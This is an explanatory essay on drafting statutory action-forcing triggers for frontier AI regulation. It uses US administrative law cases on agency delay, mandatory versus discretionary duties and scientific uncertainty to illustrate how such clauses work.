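# Drafting action-forcing triggers into AI risk legislation

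## What is an action-forcing trigger, and what problem does it solve?

An action-forcing trigger is a clause in a statute that requires a regulator to take a specified action in response to a specified fact or finding. Under American labor law, for example, the Secretary of Labor must investigate when a union member files a complaint about a union election. If the Secretary finds probable cause to believe that a violation occurred, he or she must sue. Many other statutes give an official a power but let the official decide whether and when to use it.

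The difference matters most when a danger is serious and the evidence for it is incomplete. Legislators face this situation when they write laws on frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability). They can set up a regulator with strong powers, but it may still wait year after year for better evidence. A trigger lets legislators decide in advance how much evidence is enough to require action.

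### Delegation, rules and findings

Legislatures write few technical rules themselves. Congress sets an aim by statute and gives an agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), authority to work out the details. In *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, says that agencies' technical expertise is perhaps the most important reason for this delegation. It adds that more precise directions from Congress leave an agency less room to develop its own policy goals.

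The agency works out the details in a rulemaking. A valid rule binds companies and courts just as a statute does. To make one, the agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days. Then it publishes the final rule, with its reasons and its answers to the comments. An office in the White House reviews significant rules before the agency publishes them. The process takes one to two years on average, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Agency Delay*.

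Some statutes let an agency act only after an official makes a finding, which is a formal written conclusion about whether a condition named in the statute holds. For an AI model, the finding might be one sentence, "this model can give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon", with the facts and reasoning attached. Bills often open with "findings" of another sort, in which Congress gives its reasons for legislating. These impose no duty on a regulator. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), from the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for the House of Representatives, calls them generally unnecessary.

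### Why agencies stay idle

Agencies need some time to think, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety standards for American workplaces, has often taken much longer than that. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that the standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years, and more than seven years on average. Experts and officials blamed procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the rigorous standard that courts apply to OSHA's rules. Work on one standard pulled attention away from several others. The Washington Times (2012) also cited heavy pressure and lawsuits from business groups, and reported that toppling cranes had killed people during the delays.

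These causes reinforce each other. An agency that expects a lawsuit compiles a longer record to support each rule, which takes staff time it doesn't have. The companies with the most to lose from a rule are usually the ones that can best afford to sue. Sometimes the agency also doesn't know whether the danger is real.

Uncertainty is the easiest of these reasons to give in public. An agency head who cites a lack of staff invites questions from Congress about how the agency spent its last budget. Hardly anyone cites industry pressure, and admitting a fear of losing in court helps the other side. "The evidence is not yet conclusive" is nearly always true, sounds responsible, and may remain true indefinitely. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether the doubt is sincere, since the agency has the experts and often the data.

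Suppose a regulator worries that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Whether it can is a question about the model's capability, which evaluators can test. They can give one group of untrained people the model and another only a search engine, set both the same harmless stand-in task, and compare the results. The test may miss abilities that a cleverer user would draw out, but more testing reduces the uncertainty.

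It is much harder to determine whether anyone *will* hurt people with a model than whether the model has a dangerous capability. The answer depends on who gets access, what they want, whether they can obtain the materials and whether the police catch them first. Testing the model can't settle this, and the most convincing evidence would be an attack. A regulator that must find harm likely before it acts can therefore cite doubt more or less indefinitely, whereas testing can reduce doubt if the regulator must act on a demonstrated capability. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, contains both kinds of wording. Developers must assess whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", but the government's emergency power depends on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

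### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger has four parts: the trigger fact, the person who decides whether that fact exists, the action that follows, and the result if nobody acts. If the drafter leaves any of them vague, the regulator can again choose whether to act. The labor election law shows how the parts fit together.

The trigger fact is the event, measurement or report that sets off the duty. Here it is the union member's complaint. The Department of Labor's duty to investigate begins whether or not anyone there agrees with the complaint, and nobody can seriously dispute whether a complaint has arrived.

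The Secretary must then judge whether there is probable cause, as the law requires, and a reluctant Secretary might prefer never to do so. Congress dealt with this by requiring the investigation as well as the lawsuit. Many weaker clauses fail because they oblige an official to act "upon finding" a danger but not to look for one, so the official can avoid the duty by making no finding.

The required action is a civil suit, which is specific enough for a judge to see whether it has happened. When a Secretary of Labor investigated a complaint and declined to sue, the plaintiff went to court, and in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975) the Supreme Court held that judges could review the refusal. A legislature can also write the consequence of inaction into the statute with a hammer clause, a rule that takes effect automatically when the agency misses its deadline.

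The House Office of the Legislative Counsel asks anyone who wants a bill several questions, including who will carry out the policy, when it starts, and what happens if people do not follow it. The last question is mostly about private behavior, and the office suggests incentives and civil or criminal penalties. The drafter of a trigger has to ask what happens if the regulator does not follow the policy.

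### "May" and "shall"

The legal force of the action part depends largely on one verb. In House drafting style, "shall" means that the law requires an action and "may" means that the law permits it without requiring it. Here is a short AI clause written as a discretionary power:

> If an independent evaluator reports that a frontier model can substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the Secretary may issue an order restricting public access to the model.

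And here it is as a mandatory duty:

> If an independent evaluator reports that a frontier model can give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, the Secretary shall, within 30 days after receiving the report, issue an order restricting public access to the model.

Under the first clause, if the Secretary received the report and did nothing for a year, a court could not order the Secretary to restrict the model. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, lets people sue over inaction. But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that such a suit can go ahead only if the agency failed to take a discrete action that the law requires. A clause saying that the Secretary "may" act does not require action. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of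 a conservation group that wanted federal protection for river herring and shad. The group lost because the statute said only that the Secretary of Commerce "may" draw up a plan if the regional fishery council had failed to submit one in time.

Under the second clause, a court could order the Secretary to issue the restriction by a set date, but could not decide what the restriction says. The Supreme Court illustrated this limit in *Norton* with a 1996 law that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to issue rules on connecting telephone networks. A judge could have ordered the commission to act promptly but could not have dictated the rules. A Secretary who dislikes the AI clause could therefore comply with the court's order by issuing a restriction that keeps almost nobody out, unless the legislature also specifies a minimum restriction.

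Even a duty written with "shall" may be unenforceable in court. *Norton* was about off-road vehicles on federal land in Utah. By statute, the Secretary of the Interior "shall continue to manage" that land so as not to spoil it for later protection as wilderness. The Court agreed that the goal was mandatory, but the statute left the means to the agency, and judges could not enforce a goal that broad. Courts would very likely treat "The Secretary shall protect the public from dangerous AI models" the same way.

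The Interior Department won another such case after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It had begun a review of its environmental procedures in 2011, then done nothing more for over six years. Under the law, agencies "shall continue to review" their procedures, and the court read this as a duty to review but not to finish. A court could easily read a clause requiring a regulator to "monitor" frontier models the same way.

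Courts sometimes err in the other direction and find a duty in permissive language. A federal appeals court held that the EPA had a duty to update its lead-dust standards, partly because of a provision that the standards "may be amended from time to time as necessary". The court also relied on Congress's stated purpose of getting rid of lead paint hazards as fast as possible. Drafters would be unwise to count on courts to read a statute this way.

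Under the FRONTIER Act, an official "shall" issue rules for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days, while the Secretary of Commerce "may" suspend a dangerous model.

### When the agency decides not to enforce

An agency has the most freedom to do nothing when it is deciding whether to take enforcement action against a particular party. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take action over the drugs, which it had never approved for executions. The FDA refused, saying that it doubted it had jurisdiction and that, in any case, it saw neither a serious danger to public health nor a blatant fraud. An appeals court sided with the prisoners, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed.

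The Court established a presumption that judges do not review an agency's decision not to enforce. It thought agencies were far better equipped than judges to weigh whether anyone broke the law, whether the agency's money would do more good elsewhere, and whether the agency would win. It added that an agency generally coerces nobody by declining to act, and it compared the choice to a prosecutor's decision not to indict. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but accused the majority of creating the presumption "out of whole cloth".

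Congress can override the presumption by giving the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers. The Court said the labor election law had done so, but the food and drug law had not. The food and drug law "authorized" investigations. It also provided that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, but the justices would not read that as an order to prosecute every violator. The lesson for drafters is to make the official the subject of "shall" and to name the facts on which the official must act.

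The scope of the presumption is still open to argument. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025), a law review article, contrasts the Court's descriptions of prosecutorial discretion as "exclusive" and "absolute" with its statements that agencies cannot simply disregard their statutory responsibilities. An order restricting one developer's model closely resembles enforcement, so a drafter who wants courts to hear challenges to inaction should assume that the presumption applies and write the clause to rebut it.

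### Dates and penalties

Even a firm duty leaves room to wait if nobody has set a date. The Congressional Research Service describes a range of timing tools, from no timing rule at all to a penalty for lateness. Applied to a duty to write security rules for frontier models, they would look like this:

| Tool | Possible wording | If the agency is late |
|---|---|---|
| No timing rule | "The Secretary shall issue security rules." | The agency must still act within a "reasonable time", but courts usually defer to it |
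| Non-binding time frame | "It is the sense of Congress that the Secretary should issue the rules within 12 months." | A court counts the missed date as one factor among several |
| Statutory deadline | "The Secretary shall issue the rules within 12 months." | Some courts order action as a matter of course; others still weigh the agency's reasons |
| Penalty for lateness (hammer clause) | "If the Secretary has not issued final rules within 12 months, the proposed rules become final." | The penalty takes effect without a lawsuit |

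All four exist in American law. Congress has said that officials "should" process immigration applications within 180 days. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, it gave the Coast Guard one year to set standards for devices that monitor the level and pressure in tanks. In 1990, it wrote a hammer clause for food labels like the one in the table.

Congress sets no deadline for the vast majority of federal rules, partly because it often delegates subjects that are complicated, and the agency usually has a better idea of how long the work will take. A deadline that is too short can produce a worse rule. But without a deadline, an agency can cite uncertainty as a reason for delay at every stage, and a court will usually give that argument some weight. A deadline makes the argument weaker, and in some courts useless. Under a hammer clause, the default takes effect on the date Congress chose, even if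 the agency is still uncertain.

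## When may an agency decline to act because the science is uncertain?

Scientific uncertainty is a weaker reason for an agency to wait when a statute requires it to act on a finding than when the statute merely permits action. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2007 that an agency facing such a duty can refuse to decide whether to make the finding only for reasons grounded in the statute, or because the uncertainty is too profound for a reasoned judgment. Agencies have still found ways around such duties. In February 2026, for example, the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare without deciding whether the science behind it was right.

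Most of the case law comes from the Clean Air Act, and it begins with lead.

### Lead in gasoline

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut, year by year, the lead they added to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and the Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the EPA had not shown this. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large enough doses, but people also took it in from food, water and old paint, and the EPA could not say how much harm the lead from cars was doing.

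The case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to national environmental rules, where a three-judge panel first sided with the company. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel wanted facts showing that car exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the human body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. Under that test, the EPA could not have acted until it could isolate the harm from one source of lead among several.

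In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reheard a challenge to EPA regulations and upheld them by five votes to four. The decision allows the EPA to assess a risk and, if it is significant, to act before any harm occurs. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that agencies regulating such risks must work with conflicting evidence and sometimes with "little or no evidence at all". He reasoned that danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so a small chance of a grave harm can justify action, as can a large chance of a lesser one. The EPA could rely on many inconclusive studies that pointed the same way and did not need a single decisive one.

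A commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter argued that Wright could fit the case into ordinary judicial review only by playing down how unusual this kind of prediction was. The criticism has some force, because judges who defer to an agency's prediction of danger may defer just as readily when it predicts safety. Congress nevertheless took Wright's side in 1977, when it changed the test for vehicle emissions from pollution that "endangers" health to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" it.

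In *Ethyl*, the agency wanted to regulate and the statute permitted it to. The decision therefore means that an agency can no longer excuse inaction by saying it has no power to act until it has proof, but it doesn't give anyone a way to force a reluctant agency to act.

### When the agency has already conceded the danger

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, wanted the EPA to limit lead in the air from every source, including smelters. The Clean Air Act required the EPA's Administrator to keep a list of harmful pollutants. Once the Administrator lists a pollutant, the EPA must publish the scientific evidence and set a national air quality standard, and the states must make plans to meet it.

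The Act set two factual conditions for listing a pollutant. It had to have an adverse effect on public health or welfare and come from numerous or diverse sources. The EPA conceded that lead met both conditions, as the appeals court recorded in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Train*. But the Act also described the listed pollutants as ones for which the Administrator "plans to issue air quality criteria". The EPA had no such plans for lead and argued that it could therefore choose whether to list it.

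The argument failed in two courts. The district court in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Train* accepted that the Administrator had "much discretion" in deciding whether a pollutant harms health, but held that none remained once he had decided that it did and that it came from the kinds of sources the law specified. The appeals court in New York agreed in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Train* (1976), an opinion by Judge J. Joseph Smith, reasoning that "shall" would mean nothing if an agency could escape a duty by not planning to carry it out. The EPA listed lead and set a national standard in 1978, although cutting lead in gasoline did more to reduce lead in the air.

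The NRDC won largely because the EPA conceded that lead was harmful. The agency could hardly have denied it, since it was defending its gasoline rules in the D.C. Circuit on that ground. A regulator that had never examined lead would have had no finding of harm to concede. The phrase about plans also shows how careless drafting can spoil a trigger, because it let the agency claim that its own intentions were part of the trigger fact.

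### *Massachusetts v. EPA* and profound uncertainty

In the next major case, the agency had conceded nothing. In 1999, private organizations petitioned the EPA to regulate four greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide, from new cars. The Clean Air Act provides that the Administrator "shall" set standards for emissions from new vehicles that "in his judgment" contribute to air pollution which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare.

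In 2003, the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases. It claimed that it had no power to do so, and that regulating them would be unwise even if it did. It cited the remaining uncertainty about climate change and the existing voluntary programs. It also feared that regulation would weaken the president's position in negotiations with developing countries.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA could avoid regulating them only if it determined that they do not contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they do. The Court said that voluntary programs and diplomacy, whatever their merits as policy, had nothing to do with whether the gases endanger anyone, which was the question Congress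 had asked.

The Court allowed an agency to decline to act if the uncertainty is "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment", but the agency "must say so". An agency relying on this exception therefore has to state publicly that it cannot form a judgment, and explain why. Listing what scientists still dispute and concluding that waiting would be better, as the EPA did in 2003, is not enough.

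The uncertainty must also concern the statutory question. An agency may be unsure how far the seas will rise by 2100 and still know enough to say that a danger "may reasonably be anticipated". The exception is therefore narrower under a precautionary test than under one that requires proof of harm, because evidence that a serious danger is plausible may be enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it, even if it proves nothing.

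Suppose Congress copied the structure of the vehicle provision into an AI law, with a duty to restrict any model that in the regulator's judgment can substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The Court's reasoning would sort the regulator's possible excuses roughly like this:

| The EPA's reason for not regulating | An AI regulator's equivalent | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|
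| The gases do not contribute to the danger | "Tests show that the model gives no substantial help" | Yes, if the evidence supports it |
| The uncertainty prevents any reasoned judgment | "No available test can tell us whether the model helps" | Yes, if the regulator explains why |
| Some features of the problem remain uncertain | "The model helps, but we can't predict who would misuse it" | No |
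| Voluntary programs already exist | "Developers have promised to be careful" | No |
| Regulation would weaken the president's hand abroad | "A restriction would complicate talks with China" | No |

The EPA did not use the second reason in its 2003 refusal, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide how much uncertainty is enough to justify declining to act. An agency head who relied on that reason would take some risk, because opponents would search the agency's own reports for statements that it understood the problem, and new evidence could invalidate the explanation within a year or two.

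The exception has a serious gap, however, because the Court did not require the EPA to do anything to reduce its uncertainty. This mattered little for climate change, which thousands of scientists were already studying. But the developer of a new AI model may hold nearly all the evidence about it, and if neither the developer nor the regulator has a duty to test the model, the regulator can leave the uncertainty unresolved for as long as it likes.

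The Court's phrase "cannot or will not" also leaves unclear which reasons other than uncertainty an agency may give for declining to act. Courts have accepted some. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let the EPA deny a petition to add coal mines to a list of regulated pollution sources. The EPA cited its limited budget and more pressing work, and did not claim that coal mines were harmless or that their effects were unknowable.

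Justice Antonin Scalia thought the majority had invented the rule. The Act requires regulation once the Administrator has made the judgment, but it does not list acceptable reasons for putting the judgment off. Scalia (2007) was willing to assume that an Administrator with no reasonable basis for delay must decide at once, but he thought the EPA's policy reasons met that standard. His reading of the text is plausible, and none of the five justices in the majority still sits on the Court. Legislators who want the rule in *Massachusetts* to apply to an AI regulator would be safer writing it into the statute than trusting later judges to find it there.

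### "In his judgment"

In 2007, the states and environmental groups won an order requiring the EPA to give a lawful answer. The Court expressly left open whether the agency had to make a finding, so the EPA could still have answered no.

The statute requires the Administrator to set standards for emissions that "in his judgment" contribute to dangerous air pollution, so the trigger depends partly on what the Administrator concludes. Without those three words, a judge could have asked whether a given emission does contribute. A court can still check whether the Administrator considered the evidence, applied the right test and gave sensible reasons, but it will not usually replace the Administrator's conclusion with its own. When experts disagree, an agency can therefore often defend either answer.

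According to the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), Congress first used the phrase in 1965, before the agency existed, when it gave the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare the job of regulating car exhaust. Congress did not know which chemicals would turn out to be harmful, and leaving the judgment to an official spared it from amending the law each time scientists identified another.

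The drawback is that an official who doesn't want the duty has some control over whether it arises, and controls when it does if Congress has set no deadline. The EPA lost Massachusetts v. EPA in April 2007. In July 2008 it asked for comments on whether and how to regulate greenhouse gases, and it made no finding until December 2009, under a new president and ten years after the petition.

### Findings that cost too much to make

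An agency sometimes avoids making a finding because the duty it would trigger is drastic. This happened with toxic air pollutants such as benzene and arsenic.

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the EPA had to list pollutants that it judged likely to cause death or serious illness. Within 180 days of listing one, it had to propose emission standards with an "ample margin of safety". That seemed reasonable for a poison with a known safe dose, but scientists could not identify one for many substances that cause cancer. On a strict reading, the standard for these had to be zero emissions, so listing a common industrial chemical might have obliged the EPA to close the plants that emitted it.

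By 1990, after twenty years, the EPA had listed eight pollutants: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, radionuclides, inorganic arsenic and coke oven emissions. It had set standards for seven of them. The delay came partly from fear of the consequences and partly from years of argument about how to estimate cancer risks at low doses. Those arguments were easier to prolong because the EPA had no duty to act until it listed a substance, and because nobody at the agency was eager to learn what a zero standard would do to the chemical industry. In 1990 Congress abandoned this arrangement and wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the statute, with a default rule in case the EPA was late.

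A tougher consequence can therefore make a regulator less likely to find that a trigger has been met. An AI law might require a model with a certain dangerous capability to come off the market at once. If the model earns its developer billions of dollars and hospitals and banks depend on it, the regulator will be under heavy pressure to conclude that the tests were ambiguous. The regulator could make the finding much more easily if the first consequences were tighter security and further testing.

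### Declining to decide: Egypt in 2013

An official can also refuse to answer the question. On July 3, 2013, Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi, who had won an election the year before. Congress's annual spending laws barred direct aid to any government whose elected head the military had deposed in a coup. Egypt was getting about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid.

There was little doubt about the facts, since the head of the army had announced the takeover on television. Later that month, the State Department declined to decide whether it was a coup. Its spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, said that the law did not require a formal determination and that making one was not in the national interest. The ban therefore did not take effect. The administration held back some weapons in October, but as a matter of policy, so it could choose which weapons and for how long. Congress made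 an exception for Egypt in the next spending law.

The State Department's reason closely resembled the foreign policy argument that the Supreme Court had rejected six years earlier in *Massachusetts*. But somebody could take the EPA to court. The U.S. Supreme Court (2007) stressed that Congress had given Massachusetts a procedural right to challenge the agency's rejection of a petition. The coup provision gave nobody the right to ask for a determination, required no official to make one and set no date for it, so it depended on the executive branch to announce a fact it preferred not to.

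An AI statute could easily have the same defect. If it forbade federal agencies to buy any model that had "caused a catastrophic incident" but assigned no one to decide which incidents were catastrophic, officials could keep buying a model while declining to say whether an incident it caused met that description.

### The endangerment finding and its repeal

The EPA's 2009 finding shows how much regulation a trigger can lead to once an agency makes the required finding. The EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and that emissions from new vehicles contribute to that danger. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), the first greenhouse gas standards for vehicles followed in 2010, and the EPA amended them and issued new ones many times. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012, and the Supreme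 Court never reviewed it.

The vehicle standards depended on the finding, so an opponent could eliminate all of them by repealing it. President Donald Trump ordered a review of the finding on the first day of his second term, and the EPA announced its repeal on February 12, 2026. According to the EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the repeal was the largest deregulatory action in American history and would save over $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs.

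When it proposed the repeal in 2025, the EPA offered both legal and scientific grounds. The scientific one was that the Administrator, Lee Zeldin, would now judge the evidence differently, because of later developments and the uncertainties in the 2009 record. The final rule dropped this. The EPA wrote that Zeldin "continues to harbor concerns" about the science but was making no new finding, and it called its remaining grounds "legal in nature". They were:

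- **The meaning of the statute.** "Air pollution" in this part of the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. The EPA also decided that it had been wrong to make the finding separately from the emission standards, and to separate the question of danger from the question of what vehicles contribute to it.
- **The major questions doctrine.** Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it settles an issue of great economic and political importance. The EPA found no such authorization for a national climate policy.
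- **Futility.** Even if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the EPA estimated, the world would be only about 0.037°C cooler in 2100 than it would otherwise have been.

The futility argument is not purely legal, because it uses climate models. But the EPA assumed for the purposes of the rule that the models were valid, and used them to argue that regulating cars would achieve too little, not that climate change is harmless.

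The EPA gave little explanation for avoiding the science, noting only that it did not need to decide the scientific question. It probably had two reasons. First, a new scientific judgment would have been hard to defend, because the National Academies of Sciences had submitted a new report responding to the EPA's doubts, and many commenters argued that the evidence had grown stronger since 2009. Second, a legal victory would last longer. A new Administrator can change a scientific judgment, but if the courts agree that the Act does not cover global climate change, a later president cannot restore the finding without a new law.

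The legal grounds have weaknesses too. In 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act authorizes the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles if it judges that they contribute to climate change. That holding is hard to reconcile with the view that the Act covers only local and regional pollution. The EPA replies that the 2007 case was about the definition of "air pollutant" and did not require an endangerment finding. It is right that the case did not require a finding, but the objection is about whether the EPA may regulate, not whether it must. The EPA also can't expect judges to defer to its reading, because the Supreme Court told them in *Loper Bright* (2024) to decide for themselves what a statute means.

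In 2009, the EPA knew that vehicles produced only 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, but it reasoned that every contributor had to do its part. An AI regulator could easily borrow the 2026 futility argument instead. It could concede that a model is dangerous but refuse to restrict it on the ground that anyone can download a similar model from abroad.

Health groups, states, cities and others challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit, which is hearing the cases together. In April 2026, the month the repeal took effect, environmental groups and 24 state attorneys general also asked the EPA to reconsider. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, they argued that the agency had relied on technical analyses it carried out after the public comment period closed.

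A group of young people asked the court to suspend the repeal during the lawsuit. The judges refused on October 5, 2026, because the group had not met the "stringent" requirements for a suspension, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. They also refused to pause the case while the EPA reviewed the requests for reconsideration, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. By late November the court had not ruled whether the repeal was lawful.

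## How can a required finding be worded so that uncertainty does not block it?

A drafter can lower the amount of proof a finding needs, name the evidence the regulator must use, limit the reasons it may give for not making a finding, set a deadline for its decision, put the burden of proof on the company, or bar the regulator from withdrawing a finding. American statutes contain examples of all six. None of them works against every kind of uncertainty, and a regulator that wants to delay will usually find a kind that the drafter did not address.

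### A low threshold of proof

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main American law on industrial chemicals, set an unusually low threshold for one of its duties. Before Congress amended the Act in 2016, section 4(f) applied when the EPA had information indicating that there "may be a reasonable basis to conclude" that a chemical presents a significant risk of serious or widespread harm from cancer, gene mutations or birth defects. The EPA Administrator then had 180 days, plus up to 90 more for good cause, to start reducing the risk or publish a finding that it was "not unreasonable".

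In October 1979, a research institute funded by the chemical industry reported that formaldehyde, a chemical used in plywood, insulation and many other products, caused cancer in rats. A year later, a panel of federal scientists advised agencies to presume that it could cause cancer in people. According to *A Hard Look at Federal Regulation of Formaldehyde* (Ashford, Ryan and Caldart, 1983), EPA officials decided in March 1981 that formaldehyde met the section 4(f) threshold, and they drafted a notice announcing an expedited investigation.

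Anne Gorsuch, the new Administrator, arrived in May. That month the EPA also received a letter in which a lawyer for the Formaldehyde Institute, an industry group, argued that nothing had "triggered" section 4(f). Gorsuch's deputy delayed the notice and called three closed meetings. The institute picked everyone who attended from outside the EPA, except for one or two scientists at each meeting. In February 1982 the agency announced that it would not use section 4(f).

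John Todhunter, the assistant administrator who wrote the explanation, accepted that formaldehyde caused cancer in rats and might do so in people under some conditions. But he decided that a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 or less was not "significant", and that, given the poor exposure data, "one cannot reasonably conclude" that the risk was significant. The statute required only a finding that there *may be* a reasonable basis for that conclusion. Another official wanted to keep the section for "a crash effort to remedy a very serious hazard", although the first action taken under it could be as mild as a warning label.

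The rewriting began before Gorsuch, in 1980 under President Carter, when the EPA's lawyers read "may" as a "reasonably high probability" because the agency had too few staff to pursue every possible risk. Ashford and colleagues object that this reading makes section 4(f) duplicate other parts of the Act. Their argument about the text is stronger, though Ashford wasn't neutral, since he had worked on an MIT study of formaldehyde that OSHA's new leadership rejected.

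Three agencies had much the same evidence in early 1982, and the one with the lowest threshold did not act:

| Agency | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | There "may be a reasonable basis to conclude" that the risk is significant | Declined to act, February 1982 |
| OSHA | Workers face a "grave danger" and need an emergency standard | Declined to act, January 1982 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | The product presents an unreasonable risk of injury | Banned formaldehyde foam insulation, February 1982; a court struck down the ban in 1983 for lack of evidence |

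The agency's leadership seems to have mattered more than the wording. Gorsuch, her deputy and Todhunter all resigned in March 1983. The journal article *Formaldehyde* reported that in 1984 the EPA reversed itself and gave formaldehyde priority under section 4(f), because large numbers of clothing workers and mobile-home residents breathed it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as a human carcinogen in 2004. The EPA's *Formaldehyde Unreasonable Risk Determination* (2024) found that 58 of the 63 uses examined contributed significantly to an unreasonable risk. A year later the agency was reconsidering some of the hazard values behind that finding.

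An AI clause with the same threshold might read:

> If information available to the Secretary indicates that there may be a reasonable basis to conclude that a frontier model can give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, the Secretary shall restrict public access to the model within 60 days.

Lowering the required certainty deals with thin or mixed evidence about whether the model has the capability. It does not settle how much help is "substantial", and a reluctant Secretary would probably dispute that instead. Todhunter chose his own figure for a significant risk because Congress hadn't supplied one. A drafter who lowers the required certainty should therefore also specify how large the effect must be, preferably as a number.

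### Naming the evidence

Even with a low threshold, a regulator can also delay a finding by waiting for the next study. In 1990, Congress set dates for ending production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Section 606 of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to speed up that schedule if, after assessing "credible current scientific information", the Administrator determines that a faster one "may be necessary" to protect health and the environment. Information can be credible without being conclusive, and "current" rules out waiting for future studies.

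Environmental groups petitioned for a faster schedule in December 1991. Two months later, NASA scientists reported record levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the Northern Hemisphere, and President George H. W. Bush moved the end of CFC production from 2000 to the end of 1995. The EPA wrote the new date into its rules in 1993.

The wording only partly explains the result. Manufacturers were already developing substitutes, and section 606 also requires the EPA to act, without making any scientific judgment, if the countries in the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, agree to a faster schedule. They did so in November 1992.

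The Endangered Species Act requires the Fish and Wildlife Service to decide whether to protect a species "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available". In 1997 a federal judge ruled that the Service had wrongly demanded conclusive evidence before protecting the Canada lynx, and the Service listed the lynx as threatened in 2000. Another judge ordered the Service to count the Queen Charlotte goshawks, a type of hawk, in southeast Alaska. The D.C. Circuit reversed him in 2000 because the Act requires the Service to use the best data *available*, not to collect more.

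Clauses of this kind can also help industry, because an agency that must use current evidence must use it even when it is reassuring. The EPA once refused to set a drinking-water goal that matched the best evidence on chloroform, because future evidence might contradict it. A chlorine industry group sued and won. Judge Florence Pan recalled the case in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Regan* (2023).

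An AI statute could provide that "the Secretary shall make the finding on the basis of the best capability evaluations available on the day the decision is due." This would prevent the Secretary from delaying in the hope of better tests next year. That hope is nearly always reasonable in AI, so it could justify waiting forever. But the wording does not help if nobody has tested the model. Section 606 addresses this problem by providing that if the EPA lacks the information to decide a petition, it "shall use any authority available" to get it. An AI regulator with a similar duty and the power to demand tests could not rely for long on the profound uncertainty that *Massachusetts v. EPA* accepts as an excuse.

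### Limiting the excuses

In 1982, Congress amended the Endangered Species Act to limit the Fish and Wildlife Service to three possible findings. Within 12 months of receiving a petition to protect a species that presents substantial evidence, the Service must find that protection is warranted, not warranted, or warranted but "precluded by pending proposals" to protect other species. It may use the third finding only if it is making "expeditious progress" on its list of protected species. It may not cite cost, politics or the need for further study as a reason for delay.

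The exception for other work looked narrow, and it was sensible, since the Service had too few biologists to consider every species. But a species in this category gets none of the Act's main protections. The Service must review the petition every year, but it may give the same answer each time. By 2010, 251 species were waiting. In 2011, after years of lawsuits, the Service agreed to decide on all of them by 2016.

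The Service still makes "warranted but precluded" findings. In 2014, conservationists petitioned it to protect the monarch butterfly. It made that finding in 2020 and did not propose protection until December 2024.

The Service had already found that the species needed protection, so scientific doubt did not cause these delays. One permitted reason was enough to postpone the duty for years, and each year's unfinished work became the next year's justification for delay. Starting in 1998, Congress made this worse by capping what the Service could spend on listing species.

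A drafter can instead forbid particular excuses. When Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016, it barred the EPA from considering "costs or other nonrisk factors" in deciding whether a new chemical presents an unreasonable risk, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. But such a ban leaves every other excuse available, including scientific uncertainty.

An AI statute might provide that "the Secretary may decline to restrict the model only by finding that capability evaluations show that it gives no substantial help, or that the developer has already withdrawn it". The Secretary then couldn't decline because of doubts about side questions, such as who might misuse the model. This wording wouldn't help if the Secretary's doubts fit one of the permitted reasons. If the legislature wants to allow for a staff shortage, as it may have to, it should let the Secretary use that reason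 only once, for a fixed number of days.

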